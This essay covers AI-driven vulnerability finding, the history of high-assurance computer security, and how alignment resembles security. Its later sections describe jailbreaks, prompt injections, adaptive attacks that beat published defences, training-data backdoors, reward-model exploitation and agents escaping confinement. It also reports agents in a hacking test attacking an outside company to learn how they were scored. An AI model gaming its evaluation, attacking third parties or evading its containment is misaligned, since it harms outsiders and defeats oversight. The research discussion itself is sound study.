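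Stenberg had already been unimpressed in May, when a first Mythos scan of curl reported five vulnerabilities and his team confirmed one. He called the excitement about the model mostly marketing. His result and Mozilla's are closer when measured per line of code. One flaw in curl's 178,000 lines is about 5.6 per million, while 271 flaws in Firefox's more than 20 million lines is at most 13.6 per million. Other AI tools had also scanned curl in the previous months, leading to between 200 and 300 fixes. Stenberg thinks that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than any earlier kind of code checker.

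Finding flaws this way is fairly cheap. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which produced the 1998 flaw and several dozen other findings, and about $10,000 on several hundred runs over the video program FFmpeg. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. According to Help Net Security's article, a find worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars. Microsoft's *Attackers, vuln finders and exploits* (2007) estimated a human finder's costs at "a few thousand at best", so the price per flaw may not have changed much. The larger change is that a company can now run thousands of searches at once, and engineers without security training can start them. The $3,000 that the Anderson panel allowed in 1972 for finding and using a flaw would be more than $20,000 today. By that comparison,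 half a century of patching has not made an attack more expensive, though the recent figures leave out salaries and concern very different systems.

### The people who do the repairs

Someone has to read each report, decide whether it describes a danger, and write the repair. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, more than one a day, and that he was spending almost all his time on them. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Assessing a report can take hours or days, but once the team confirms a flaw, the repair is usually quick.

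In July 2026 the curl project refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency followed, and no company bought a support contract to get faster help, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried. The lack of an emergency does not show that the reports were unimportant, because an attacker who had found a flaw that month would have had no reason to disclose it.

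Other projects are under similar strain. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low quality or AI-generated, and they worried more about burning out than about the code. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, but even with more money, people need time to learn a particular program.

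Filtering reports and attaching patches seems to help get flaws fixed. In November Microsoft and GitHub scanned six projects and got 9,791 possible flaws. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, they removed duplicates, had specialists check the rest, and sent maintainers only 99 reports, each with a proposed patch. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of these, or 56 percent, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's much larger set, though six projects willing to take part may not be typical.

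OpenAI's similar effort had developed 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, according to 24 Ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*. People still have to check such patches. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) reports that about half of the AI-written patches in a study Hoodlet co-wrote did not work. The two results don't conflict, because OpenAI tested its patches before sending them.

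### Whether defenders or attackers gain

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the end. They compare AI with random testing, which people once feared would mainly help attackers and which is now a standard tool for defenders. Developers can also scan their code and repair flaws before releasing it. Mozilla goes further, and expects that defenders of well-structured software will eventually find the remaining flaws before attackers do, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Both organisations have an interest in this view, since Anthropic, Carlini's employer, sells the tools and Mozilla wants people to trust its browser.

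The pessimistic forecast is based on the delay between a patch's release and its installation. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out a flaw from public clues, so keeping it secret until the patch is ready protects people less than it used to. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, expects "a couple years" in which every week feels like a disaster. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage for a time, especially if AI companies carelessly release such models.

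Some specialists doubt that more known flaws will mean more successful attacks. Stenberg told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic bugs that are hard to exploit. That is probably true of curl, where people had already removed the easy ones, but it is less reassuring for programs that nobody has examined closely. Reuters saw tentative support for the sceptics in the PHP case, although several companies recorded aggressive attempts to exploit those flaws.

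The forecasts differ partly because they describe different software. Mozilla employs people to repair Firefox, and the browser updates itself on most computers within days, so a flaw found in it is soon of little use to attackers. The old copy of curl's library in the power company's system folder will stay there until the maker of some unidentified program replaces it, so each newly published flaw in it adds to the risk.

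AI has also weakened Rescorla's argument for keeping flaws secret, which assumed that other people would rarely find the same flaw. In 2026 different people run similar models over the same code, and curl regularly receives reports of the same flaw from more than one of them. Disclosure is the better choice under his own formula when attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway. Stenberg's team has drawn a similar conclusion and now publishes many of the less serious reports before assessing them, so that anyone can help.

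## What the cases delivered and why high assurance stalled

Five of the nine cases have never reached wide use, and the other four each took more than ten years to reach it. The dates below are approximate because deciding when an idea began is often a matter of judgement.

| Case | Idea | First working system | Wide use | Why it stopped or spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security kernel (Anderson report) | 1972 | Mid-1970s, MITRE's prototype | None | The Air Force stopped paying, and manufacturers saw few buyers |
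| Multics | 1965 | 1969 at MIT, on sale in 1973 | None | It was expensive and needed special hardware |
| Early proof projects | 1973 | 1979, a preliminary KVM/370 | None | Programs changed faster than people could prove them |
| Orange Book | 1979 | 1984, the first ratings | 1990s, lower classes only | Agencies had to buy C2, and few buyers wanted more |
| seL4 (proof of a kernel's code) | 1974, at UCLA | 2009 | None | Products need rebuilding around it |
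| Memory-safe languages | Late 1950s | About 1960, Lisp | 1990s for applications, about 2020 for system software | Rust removed the need for garbage collection |
| Capability machines | 1966 | Early 1970s, Plessey 250 | 1988, IBM's AS/400 only | Unix and C programs did not suit them |
| CHERI | 2010 | 2010s, full speed in 2022 | None yet | It needs new chips |
| Patching | Before 1972 | Before 1972 | By the 1990s | It works on any product after sale |

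Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, estimated that software practice lagged research by about twenty years, and he considered the gap healthy. A company that adopts unfinished research fails if the research fails, and if the research succeeds, competitors who waited can use the improved version. This is a reasonable defence of manufacturers who ignored code proofs in 1980, but a weak one for leaving out array checks, which Hoare's own Algol compiler was already making in the 1960s.

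### Which cases pass the test

The test of reliable output requires prediction, repetition and use. The Orange Book has two rows in the table because its lower and higher classes fared very differently.

| Case | Prediction | Repetition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security kernel | Claimed, hardly tested | Yes | No |
| Multics | Only for buffer overruns | No | No |
| Early proof projects | No | No | No |
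| Orange Book, C2 and B1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Orange Book, B2 and above | Claimed, hardly tested | By a few manufacturers | No |
| seL4 | Yes, under stated assumptions | Partly | No |
| Memory-safe languages | Yes, for one class of flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Capability machines | Partly | Yes | One product line |
| CHERI | Yes, mainly for one class of flaw | Yes | Not yet |
| Patching | No | Yes | Yes |

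Only memory-safe languages pass on all three counts, and only for memory errors. The seL4 team made the most impressive predictions, stating beforehand what an attacker in control of the helicopter's camera could not do. Its work has been only partly repeated. Other teams have proved other programs correct, such as the CompCert compiler, but the people extending seL4's own proofs come largely from the original group. Patching does well except on prediction, because a manufacturer that has repaired every known flaw can promise that the old attacks will fail but can say very little about the next one.

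Apart from memory-safe languages, only systems with few users supported strong predictions about security. People have offered at least seven explanations, each of which fits some cases well and others poorly.

### Cost, military labels and age

The high cost of proof explains much of what happened to the early proof projects, and why seL4 is small and came 35 years after UCLA's project began. It does not explain the other cases. The Orange Book never required a code proof, so Digital did not have to pay for one before it cancelled its VAX kernel. Multics and the capability machines did without proofs too. A company that adopts seL4 today gets its proof free, yet few have. They would still have to rebuild their products around a kernel that comes without a file system or network software.

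The second explanation is that the Pentagon asked for a policy few customers wanted. This fits the upper Orange Book classes very well, because anyone who bought a system for its high-assurance engineering also got its mandatory security labels. Lipner found in 2015 that an updated SCOMP was the only high-assurance product from that era still on sale. He also judged that Red Hat's SELinux and Oracle's Trusted Solaris, which have mandatory controls, had few users outside specialised national security work.

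But seL4, CHERI and most capability machines stalled too, though they imposed no military labels. Mandatory rules have also spread to Android phones, where Google has used SELinux to confine programs since 2014. Google and the phone makers write the rules, so the owners never see them. Customers therefore seem to have rejected labels they had to manage themselves, rather than mandatory control as such.

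Products also became outdated while evaluators were checking them. Under the Orange Book, a rating often applied to a version several releases old. Butler Lampson, who had named the covert channel in 1973, gave this as one reason people don't buy security in slides on Microsoft's website (2016): "Secure systems do less because they're older". An evaluation covers one version, so every release makes it less relevant. A Rust compiler repeats its checks at every build, so its guarantee doesn't age. The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date since 2009, though some changes took a lot of work. Ageing is therefore a strong argument against evaluation by committee but a much weaker one against assurance in general. It would also matter little to the owners of aircraft and industrial equipment, who keep the same software for decades.

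### Who pays when security fails

Ross Anderson argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson concluded that trouble is likely wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that loses when it fails.

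Software has the same problem, and its users make it worse. Anderson reported the economist Hal Varian's argument about attacks in which thousands of hijacked computers flood a website. A computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but she would hardly pay $1 to stop somebody using that machine to attack Amazon.

Software markets make things worse because three of their features together tend to produce one dominant firm. A product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers who have bought programs and training for one system find it costly to switch. A manufacturer that spends an extra year on assurance may therefore arrive after the market has settled on a rival. For this reason, Anderson considered it perfectly rational in many markets to "ship it on Tuesday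 and get it right by version 3".

A new operating system also needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson argued that a very small trusted computing base was unlikely to appear soon for this reason, although researchers had understood its value since the early 1970s. It also explains why most Windows NT programs ran with administrator rights or needed dangerously powerful services switched on, even though the system had access controls.

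Buyers also cannot tell secure products from insecure ones, and Anderson borrowed George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to show the result:

1. Owners offer 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which.
2. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will pay the average, $2,000.
3. At that price, the owners of good cars refuse to sell.
4. Buyers notice that only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

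Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so a company that spends heavily on assurance struggles to charge more for its product. Independent ratings are the usual remedy, but their reliability depends on who pays for them. The American government itself relied on the products it rated under the Orange Book. Under the European scheme and the Common Criteria, the manufacturer paid a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product, and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the system satisfactory in none of them. Because these cases had already gone wrong, they cannot show how often evaluations fail, but they are consistent with the later finding that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

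The car model fits the ordinary software market and the lower ratings, but it fits A1 poorly because a reliable label does not help if customers do not value what it certifies. Buyers could see from the published list that SCOMP had the highest rating available, and Honeywell still sold fewer than 30.

Liability has a better record. Hoare wrote that error rates in industry have fallen dramatically whenever the people who made the errors had to bear their cost. The Pentagon, which would have suffered from a failure, paid for the Blacker encryption devices and the rebuilt helicopter, and both projects were finished. Google has to repair Android's flaws, and it moved to Rust. The Air Force is an exception. It let Project Guardian end even though its own panel estimated that it was losing $100 million a year. This may be partly because the officers who controlled the budget did not feel the loss,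 which the panel had spread over many commands and years.

### Whether users were right to prefer features

Lampson was less critical of customers. In the abstract of *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004), he asked why almost every system in service was extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research. He answered that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, so people learn from experience how little they can get away with. Because there had been little damage, they decided they did not need much.

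*Usable Security* (Lampson, 2009) argued that users who ignore or work around security are "probably doing the right thing", because it is so hard to use and forcing them to comply would mean less useful work got done. Software developers face a similar trade-off, because security interferes with features and delays the product. Lampson judged computer security by the standard of ordinary life, where people are content with locks and police that are good enough.

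MacKenzie, one of the historians of the Pentagon's programme, used Edinburgh University's time-sharing system for many years. He and Pottinger report that even in the late 1980s each password had only four letters, could be an English word, and never had to change. Four letters allow 456,976 combinations, and far fewer if people choose words. Nobody there was guarding military secrets, so longer passwords might well have caused more irritation than the added security was worth.

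Lampson's explanation fits more of the cases than any other single one, including Multics, the VAX kernel, SCOMP and the unused mandatory controls. It also predicts that demand for security should rise with damage, which is roughly what happened. Virus Bulletin's *In search of a secure operating system* (2013) recalls that any program running on Microsoft's MS-DOS had unrestricted use of the machine, and that manufacturers added more and more protection as networks and threats grew. Microsoft halted work on Windows in 2002, after the worms of 2001.

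"Probably doing the right thing" is harder to accept as a description of users collectively than individually. The owner of a hijacked computer may not notice it attacking somebody else, so she learns from experience only about her own losses. Experience is also a bad guide to rare, very large losses, and Lampson wrote of waiting for a catastrophe. Users may have chosen sensibly for themselves and still left society with too little security. Ross Anderson's and Lampson's accounts are compatible on this point.

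### Old software, and attackers who search

Customers also needed their existing programs to keep running. This need explains the trouble capability machines had with C, and it shaped CHERI from the start. Compatibility seems to have been necessary but not sufficient for wide use. The main evidence that more was needed is Digital's VAX kernel, which ran two existing operating systems with few changes and still found too few buyers. seL4 can also run Linux in a virtual machine.

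Attackers also adapted, most clearly to the defences that left C's memory errors in place, but this explains little about why high assurance stalled. The kind of overflow that the Anderson panel described in 1972 kept working for decades, so attackers often did not need new techniques. Few of them ever faced a high-assurance system, and new attacks ought to have made customers more willing to buy one.

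Attackers matter more to the question in the title of Hoare's paper, "How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?" In the 1970s it seemed reasonable to predict that unreliability would limit program size, since professional code contained one to ten errors per thousand lines. By 1996 telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines, almost none of them proved. Hoare cited MacKenzie's finding that only about ten of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers came from software errors.

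He credited strict management, design reviews, testing, and spare capacity that let programmers avoid risky shortcuts. He also suggested that bugs are like two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle kind that hardly ever bites. Testing and early use remove the vicious ones. Customers then keep to the same well-worn paths through the program and seldom meet the rest. He gave an example:

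- Engineers estimate that a typical remaining error would show itself once in 5,000 years.
- Customers report 100 new ones a year, so the program contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000.
- Fixing all 100 each year would remove 100,000 in a thousand years, or 20 percent.

Hoare concluded that, at that stage, supplier and customer both benefited from leaving errors uncorrected if ordinary use rarely triggered them. That is good advice for a telephone exchange that nobody attacks, but an attacker deliberately uses a program in unusual ways. A program can be reliable enough that customers see no reason to pay for proof and still be easy to break into. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, observed that Hoare's question could still be asked two decades later, when systems were far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

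### The dispute over whether security is a science

Researchers may have been no better than customers at judging security. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot argued in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that security research often neglects practices that other sciences take for granted, especially making claims that an observation could refute.

Passwords were their main example. Nobody can refute the rule that a secure password must contain a digit because, as Herley had argued in 2016, no observation can show that a password without one is secure. If researchers define "secure" as surviving 100 trillion guesses, the rule becomes true or false by definition and doesn't predict what real attackers will do. In the late 1970s Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended mixing in digits and symbols so that people would choose more random passwords. They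 also recommended storing passwords in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to check whether the first recommendation worked. Institutions enforced the rule for about three decades before studies found that it did not have the expected effect.

Herley and van Oorschot were equally critical of treating proofs as facts about real machines. Researchers had proved the security of SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, but their mathematical model left out how real programs respond to errors. Others then used those responses to recover small pieces of encrypted messages. Some proofs guarantee very little even when their assumptions hold. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who study encryption, found that with some recommended settings, a proof guaranteed only that an attack would take more than a tiny fraction of a second.

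Fred Schneider, a computer scientist, considered cryptography close to the kind of science that security needs, and wanted systems whose security follows from first principles. Others doubt that security can resemble physics at all. Dan Geer, a security specialist, stressed that security has "sentient opponents". JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, noted in 2010 that people had created the field's entire subject matter and kept changing it. Herley and van Oorschot replied that biologists study pathogens that evolve and that few sciences have laws as neat as those of physics. These differences from physics don't exempt security researchers from testing their claims.

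Roger Schell, by contrast, blamed practitioners. He wrote in 2001 that thirty years of research had produced a rich stock of solutions and that practitioners had absorbed very little of it. The nine cases partly support him, since the remedies for overflows had long been known. On kernels, the cases give more support to Herley and van Oorschot, because hardly anybody measured whether B3 or A1 systems suffered fewer break-ins. JASON also found no generally accepted way of reporting experiments so that others could repeat them.

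The helicopter trial and Google's record with Rust show that security researchers can make testable claims. Google counted flaws per million lines of code, a figure that could have come out badly. The seL4 proof left attackers a short list of assumptions to test, which is the benefit Herley and van Oorschot grant to formal methods. Their criticism therefore applies more to much of the field's past practice than to the subject itself.

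### What did spread

Logins, access permissions, activity records, patching, automated testing, memory-safe languages and the separation of programs on phones all spread. So did some ideas from research on proving programs correct. Hoare pointed to data types, which let a compiler reject many mistakes, and to structured programming, which replaces arbitrary jumps with orderly loops and choices. IBM's senior managers accepted structured programming after a theorem showed that any program with jumps could be rewritten without them. They then told their programmers to work out how to write programs this way, and after a while the programmers did.

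Most of these methods worked with existing machines and programs, so a manufacturer could adopt them on its own in its next release, without waiting for customers to ask. Many also helped developers directly. Hoare reported programmers' estimates that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, and Google's reviewers spent less time on Rust code than on C++ code. The C2 features are a partial exception, since a purchasing rule helped spread them, but that rule worked because manufacturers could meet it by modifying products they already sold.

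High-assurance systems usually lacked at least two of these advantages. They needed a new kernel or new hardware, and the benefit went to customers who could not see it or did not want it. Among kernels, only the L4 family partly succeeded. Billions of devices run L4 kernels that nobody has proved correct. Manufacturers chose them because they wanted a small, fast kernel that kept programs apart on the chips they already used.

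## How far AI alignment resembles computer security

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Engineers train a modern AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well on examples and ratings. Nobody can read those numbers as an auditor reads source code, and the score only approximates what the makers want, so a model may pick up behaviour that scores well in training and goes wrong afterwards. If the model were much more capable than its overseers, it might do great harm before they could correct it.

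Some alignment researchers think that security specialists have already met the hardest parts of this problem. In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote that security problems and the problems of controlling AI were basically the same set, and that the AI problems would probably appear first as security problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew a looser comparison in two dialogues, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), in which a security professional called Coral lectures a philanthropist called Amber. Their combined argument has four premises:

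- Dangerous failures can be so rare that ordinary tests miss them, although a search would find them.
- In alignment, the search may come from the AI system itself or from the process that trains it.
- Protection that designers add late usually fails.
- Nobody can state the goal precisely.

If all four hold, developers cannot make a very capable system safe by testing it and repairing whatever goes wrong.

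### Failures that tests miss

The routine that fails for one pair of 32-bit numbers illustrates the first premise. Yudkowsky gives a larger example, in which random tests would not hit a bad input before the end of the universe. He adds that the essential part is a process that selects for unusual outcomes, which need not be an intelligent attacker.

He recommends designs that rest on fewer assumptions. A programmer who worries about a stolen password file might encrypt it, hide the key, and then hide a key to the key. Storing only a scrambled version that nobody can unscramble is better, because then the theft matters much less. Similarly, developers who fear that an AI might improve itself overnight should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval, rather than try to guess how fast it could improve. This works at any speed as long as the stopping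 mechanism works.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disputed the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). A security defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But the training process does not adapt to defeat a method that gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, so Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution.

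How reassuring this is depends on how much harm the other 1 percent can do. If developers trained 100 systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of bad values, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one had them. That might be acceptable if people and the other systems could contain any bad ones.

A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argued that large companies lose a fairly steady amount to fraud each year, a small part of their costs, and reasonably refuse the elaborate precautions that security experts would like. Yudkowsky largely accepts this. Coral, a character in his dialogue, says that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that destroys nothing important when it fails, and she asks whether Amber's company could repay every customer after a bad day. Both sides tolerate errors when the losses are limited. Most mistakes by today's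 chatbots cause limited losses, but nobody has yet seen how a system more capable than its overseers would fail.

### When the search comes from inside

Yudkowsky thinks developers should never build a system that searches for something harmful and does no harm only because it has not found it. Taylor et al. (2016) similarly consider an alignment method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy.

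Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI tries to maximize the reward it receives through a channel such as a webcam. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. But a sufficiently capable agent might get more reward by taking over the channel than by doing what its makers wanted.

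Pope replies that ordinary alignment research has no such opponent, because the laws that govern training have no intentions. He accepts that a badly aligned AI would be an adversary and that security thinking would then be appropriate, but he argues that an AI that doesn't exist yet cannot interfere with today's research. He concludes that researchers should aim to avoid creating a hostile system.

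Yudkowsky has the same aim. According to a passage in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he thinks nobody should ever build a powerful adversary in any context, because defeating one would be hopeless. He and Pope disagree about how hard it is to avoid building one. Arbital argues that making a non-adversarial AI takes scrutiny much like a security engineer's, because its makers must ask whether it could score well in some clever way they had not intended.

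Training can also find flaws. Many alignment methods use a second model to score the main model's answers. Suppose the second model overrates one answer in 10,000 and scores those answers above every good one. A person who checks 100 answers at random has only a 1 percent chance of seeing the problem. But if training in effect picks the best-scoring of 50,000 candidates, there is a 99.3 percent chance that it picks a bad one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay from the research organisation FAR AI, notes that the adversary in such a case may be a fairly stupid optimisation process.

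This weakens Pope's claim that training is not adversarial, at least for methods that rely on a helper. His remedy is to avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions, but he admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned scoring systems that they don't fully understand. The FAR AI essay discusses making the helpers harder to fool or finding methods that still work when they are fooled. It favors the second approach because many researchers have worked on robustness with only modest progress.

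Pope's argument about the finished model is stronger. Even the most moral person would probably do wrong under enough pain or starvation, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. People try to avoid situations that would lead them to do wrong, and Pope thinks developers can more easily teach a model to do the same than make it immune to every possible attack.

Christiano expected hostile users to expose many alignment problems early, while the stakes were low. One reader objected that a model might misbehave only when its input contained a particular password, which outsiders would be very unlikely to guess. The trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics worked this way.

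There is some recent evidence of AI systems searching where nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored, according to the evaluation organisation METR, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Because the tests called for hacking, these incidents are weak evidence of how models behave when doing other work.

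Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use parables and analogies in place of evidence. The three have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their work will destroy the world. Their complaint is still a fair criticism of the dialogues, which illustrate the argument without testing it. It is a less fair criticism of the general point about search, which the history of software flaws supports well.

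### Protection added late

Amber has invested in a company that plans to think about the security of its trading drones once it has a working prototype. Coral answers that nobody can add robustness to a finished system, much as the Anderson panel had said about operating systems in 1972. She says every part that an attacker can reach, and every part that interacts with it, has to be robust. Such a system can do less, and her example is OpenBSD, which can do less than a tenth of what Ubuntu Linux does.

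One critic of the dialogues cited PayPal in response. The company succeeded largely because it fought fraud well, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem. The example shows that a company can add good protection later, but PayPal could learn from its losses because it could survive each one.

Pope's objection is that machine learning rewards different habits from security engineering. A programmer who changes the order of the steps that protect a password can make them nearly useless. Neural networks, the kind of program that developers train, are much more forgiving:

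- Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network usually does little damage.
- Researchers can train copies of a model on different tasks, then add the changes together to get one model that does several of them.
- Doubling the size of a model or its training data usually works without other adjustments, and larger models are often more robust.

He also points out that existing alignment methods have generally kept working on new kinds of model. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He expects the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems.

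These observations are good evidence that developers can add some kinds of training late, and a good reason not to treat every change to a model as dangerous. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because a network that performs well on average after someone swaps two layers may still misbehave on some inputs.

### Saying what the system should do

A program can check the rule "a Secret user may not read a Top Secret file", but "do not produce harmful text" is much harder to check, as *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper discusses *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to give answers that its makers trained it to refuse. Researchers first measured success by looking for certain phrases in the answer, but now they often ask another language model to judge.

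The judges used to decide whether a model's answers are harmful can be wrong. Many count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score even though both miss the same harmful answers. People who are not experts also have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so researchers must also measure how helpful a model remains once it is defended.

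Some researchers think defenders have a simpler goal with chatbots than they had with image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly and a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so developers have to decide which combinations of answers count as harmful.

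Pope doubts that anyone needs to write the goal down. He argues that a behaviour is easier to teach to a model when developers have many examples of it, and human writing contains many examples of people behaving decently. He thinks Yudkowsky chose a misleading test when he proposed making a cell-by-cell copy of a strawberry without destroying the world, because nobody has examples of people doing that.

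He also thinks a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. One commenter on his essay replied that good teaching does need some of it, because teachers must choose examples carefully so that pupils infer the right rule. The commenter added that children already have their own way of learning values from the people around them, so their response to good examples doesn't show that an AI will respond the same way.

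Models may be able to learn acceptable values without a written definition, as Pope argues, but the strongest security methods require one. The seL4 team could prove its kernel correct only because it had a specification to check it against. Developers who rely on learned values have no such specification, so they can prove things about the software around a model much more easily than about its values.

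A reader pointed out to Christiano that security engineers usually settle for a few general principles, while a full account of human values would be far more detailed. Christiano replied that a full account might not be critical if AI systems worked effectively and left people in control of what they did next. That goal is shorter to describe, but he recognised that an AI might misunderstand what "effective control" meant.

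### A decade of broken defences

Researchers have tested one part of the analogy directly by trying to protect AI models from hostile inputs. The work began with simple cases. For example, an attacker might make a program mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, too little for most people to notice. Rando and colleagues write that even this problem remains largely unsolved after about ten years.

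*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each defence bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine learning venues. It warns that such tests may become rarer for large language models (LLMs), because they are expensive and existing attacks are inefficient.

Rando and colleagues think language models have made progress harder still. An attacker can type anything. Automatic searches over text work poorly, so skilled people often find better attacks than programs do. This also means defenders cannot easily test their defenses against the worst case. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

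Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences of four kinds. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop *prompt injections*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for another person. The developers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automatic searches not designed for the particular defence.

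Nasr and colleagues instead repeatedly tried an attack, scored the result and used the score to choose the next attempt. Depending on the defence, computer programs or people searched for attacks, and more than 500 people took part in an online contest. The papers introducing most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. In the part of the study with human attackers, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

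These defences fail the test of reliable output on prediction, because their developers' forecasts were badly wrong. The Anderson panel likewise knew of no attack team that had ever failed. But the panel estimated what each attack would cost, whereas Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and did not study how much they needed. They also tested each defence alone, and a company may combine several.

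Rando and colleagues accept that combining defences has clearly helped protect users and that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. They also worry that complicated, secret combinations of defences prevent outsiders from testing a system properly. Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the study of 12 defences, so the two are not independent, though anyone can check a successful attack.

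The results support the claim that ordinary tests miss failures that a search would find. They are much weaker evidence about whether training gives models bad values, because outside attackers caused the failures. Pope made this distinction when he noted that clever users could defeat ChatGPT, but ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards its own failure.

They are more worrying for Christiano's plan. He would have been satisfied with a system that resisted any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computers could run. Another researcher, Wei Dai, replied that he knew two ways to secure a system. One was to prove it secure, but nobody knew how to define such an adversary formally. The other was to find the flaws before the adversary did, which would fail against an opponent even slightly smarter than the people looking for them. Christiano thought the only approach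 that might work was *adversarial training*, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on them. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested used attacks in training, and none of the 12 held up against attackers who adapted.

Christiano hoped for a way to make bad inputs steadily harder to find, so the failure of simpler versions does not rule out his idea. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrow, well-defined problems, where they can at least measure progress.

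### Where alignment needs ordinary security

Alignment also depends on ordinary computer security, however closely the two problems resemble each other. Anyone who steals the numbers that make up a model can train it further until its safeguards stop working. Someone who adds material to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A company could then unknowingly ship the altered model to its customers, as Honeywell did when it shipped a trap door to the Pentagon.

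Developers can also limit the harm from a model they do not trust by restricting its access to files and networks and by monitoring what it does. These restrictions rely on the same operating systems, libraries and patches as other software. An agent that can find flaws in software may find one in the system that confines it. A formally verified kernel such as seL4 would make that much harder. But an agent needs access to e-mail, programs or the web to do useful work, and the kernel cannot check whether the agent uses that access as its owner intended.

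## What an unfinished field implies for planning alignment work

Most foundational security research never produced anything that many people used, and the research that did usually took more than ten years. If alignment research is equally slow and very powerful AI arrives within ten years, a finished theory of alignment will probably come too late for any plan that needs one. This argument depends on how long the theory and very powerful AI will each take to develop, and nobody knows either well.

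### Setting the lags against the forecasts

The best-known early forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, dates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to early 2028. The group later revised its model to allow for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* reports that the December 2025 version put superintelligence in July 2034.

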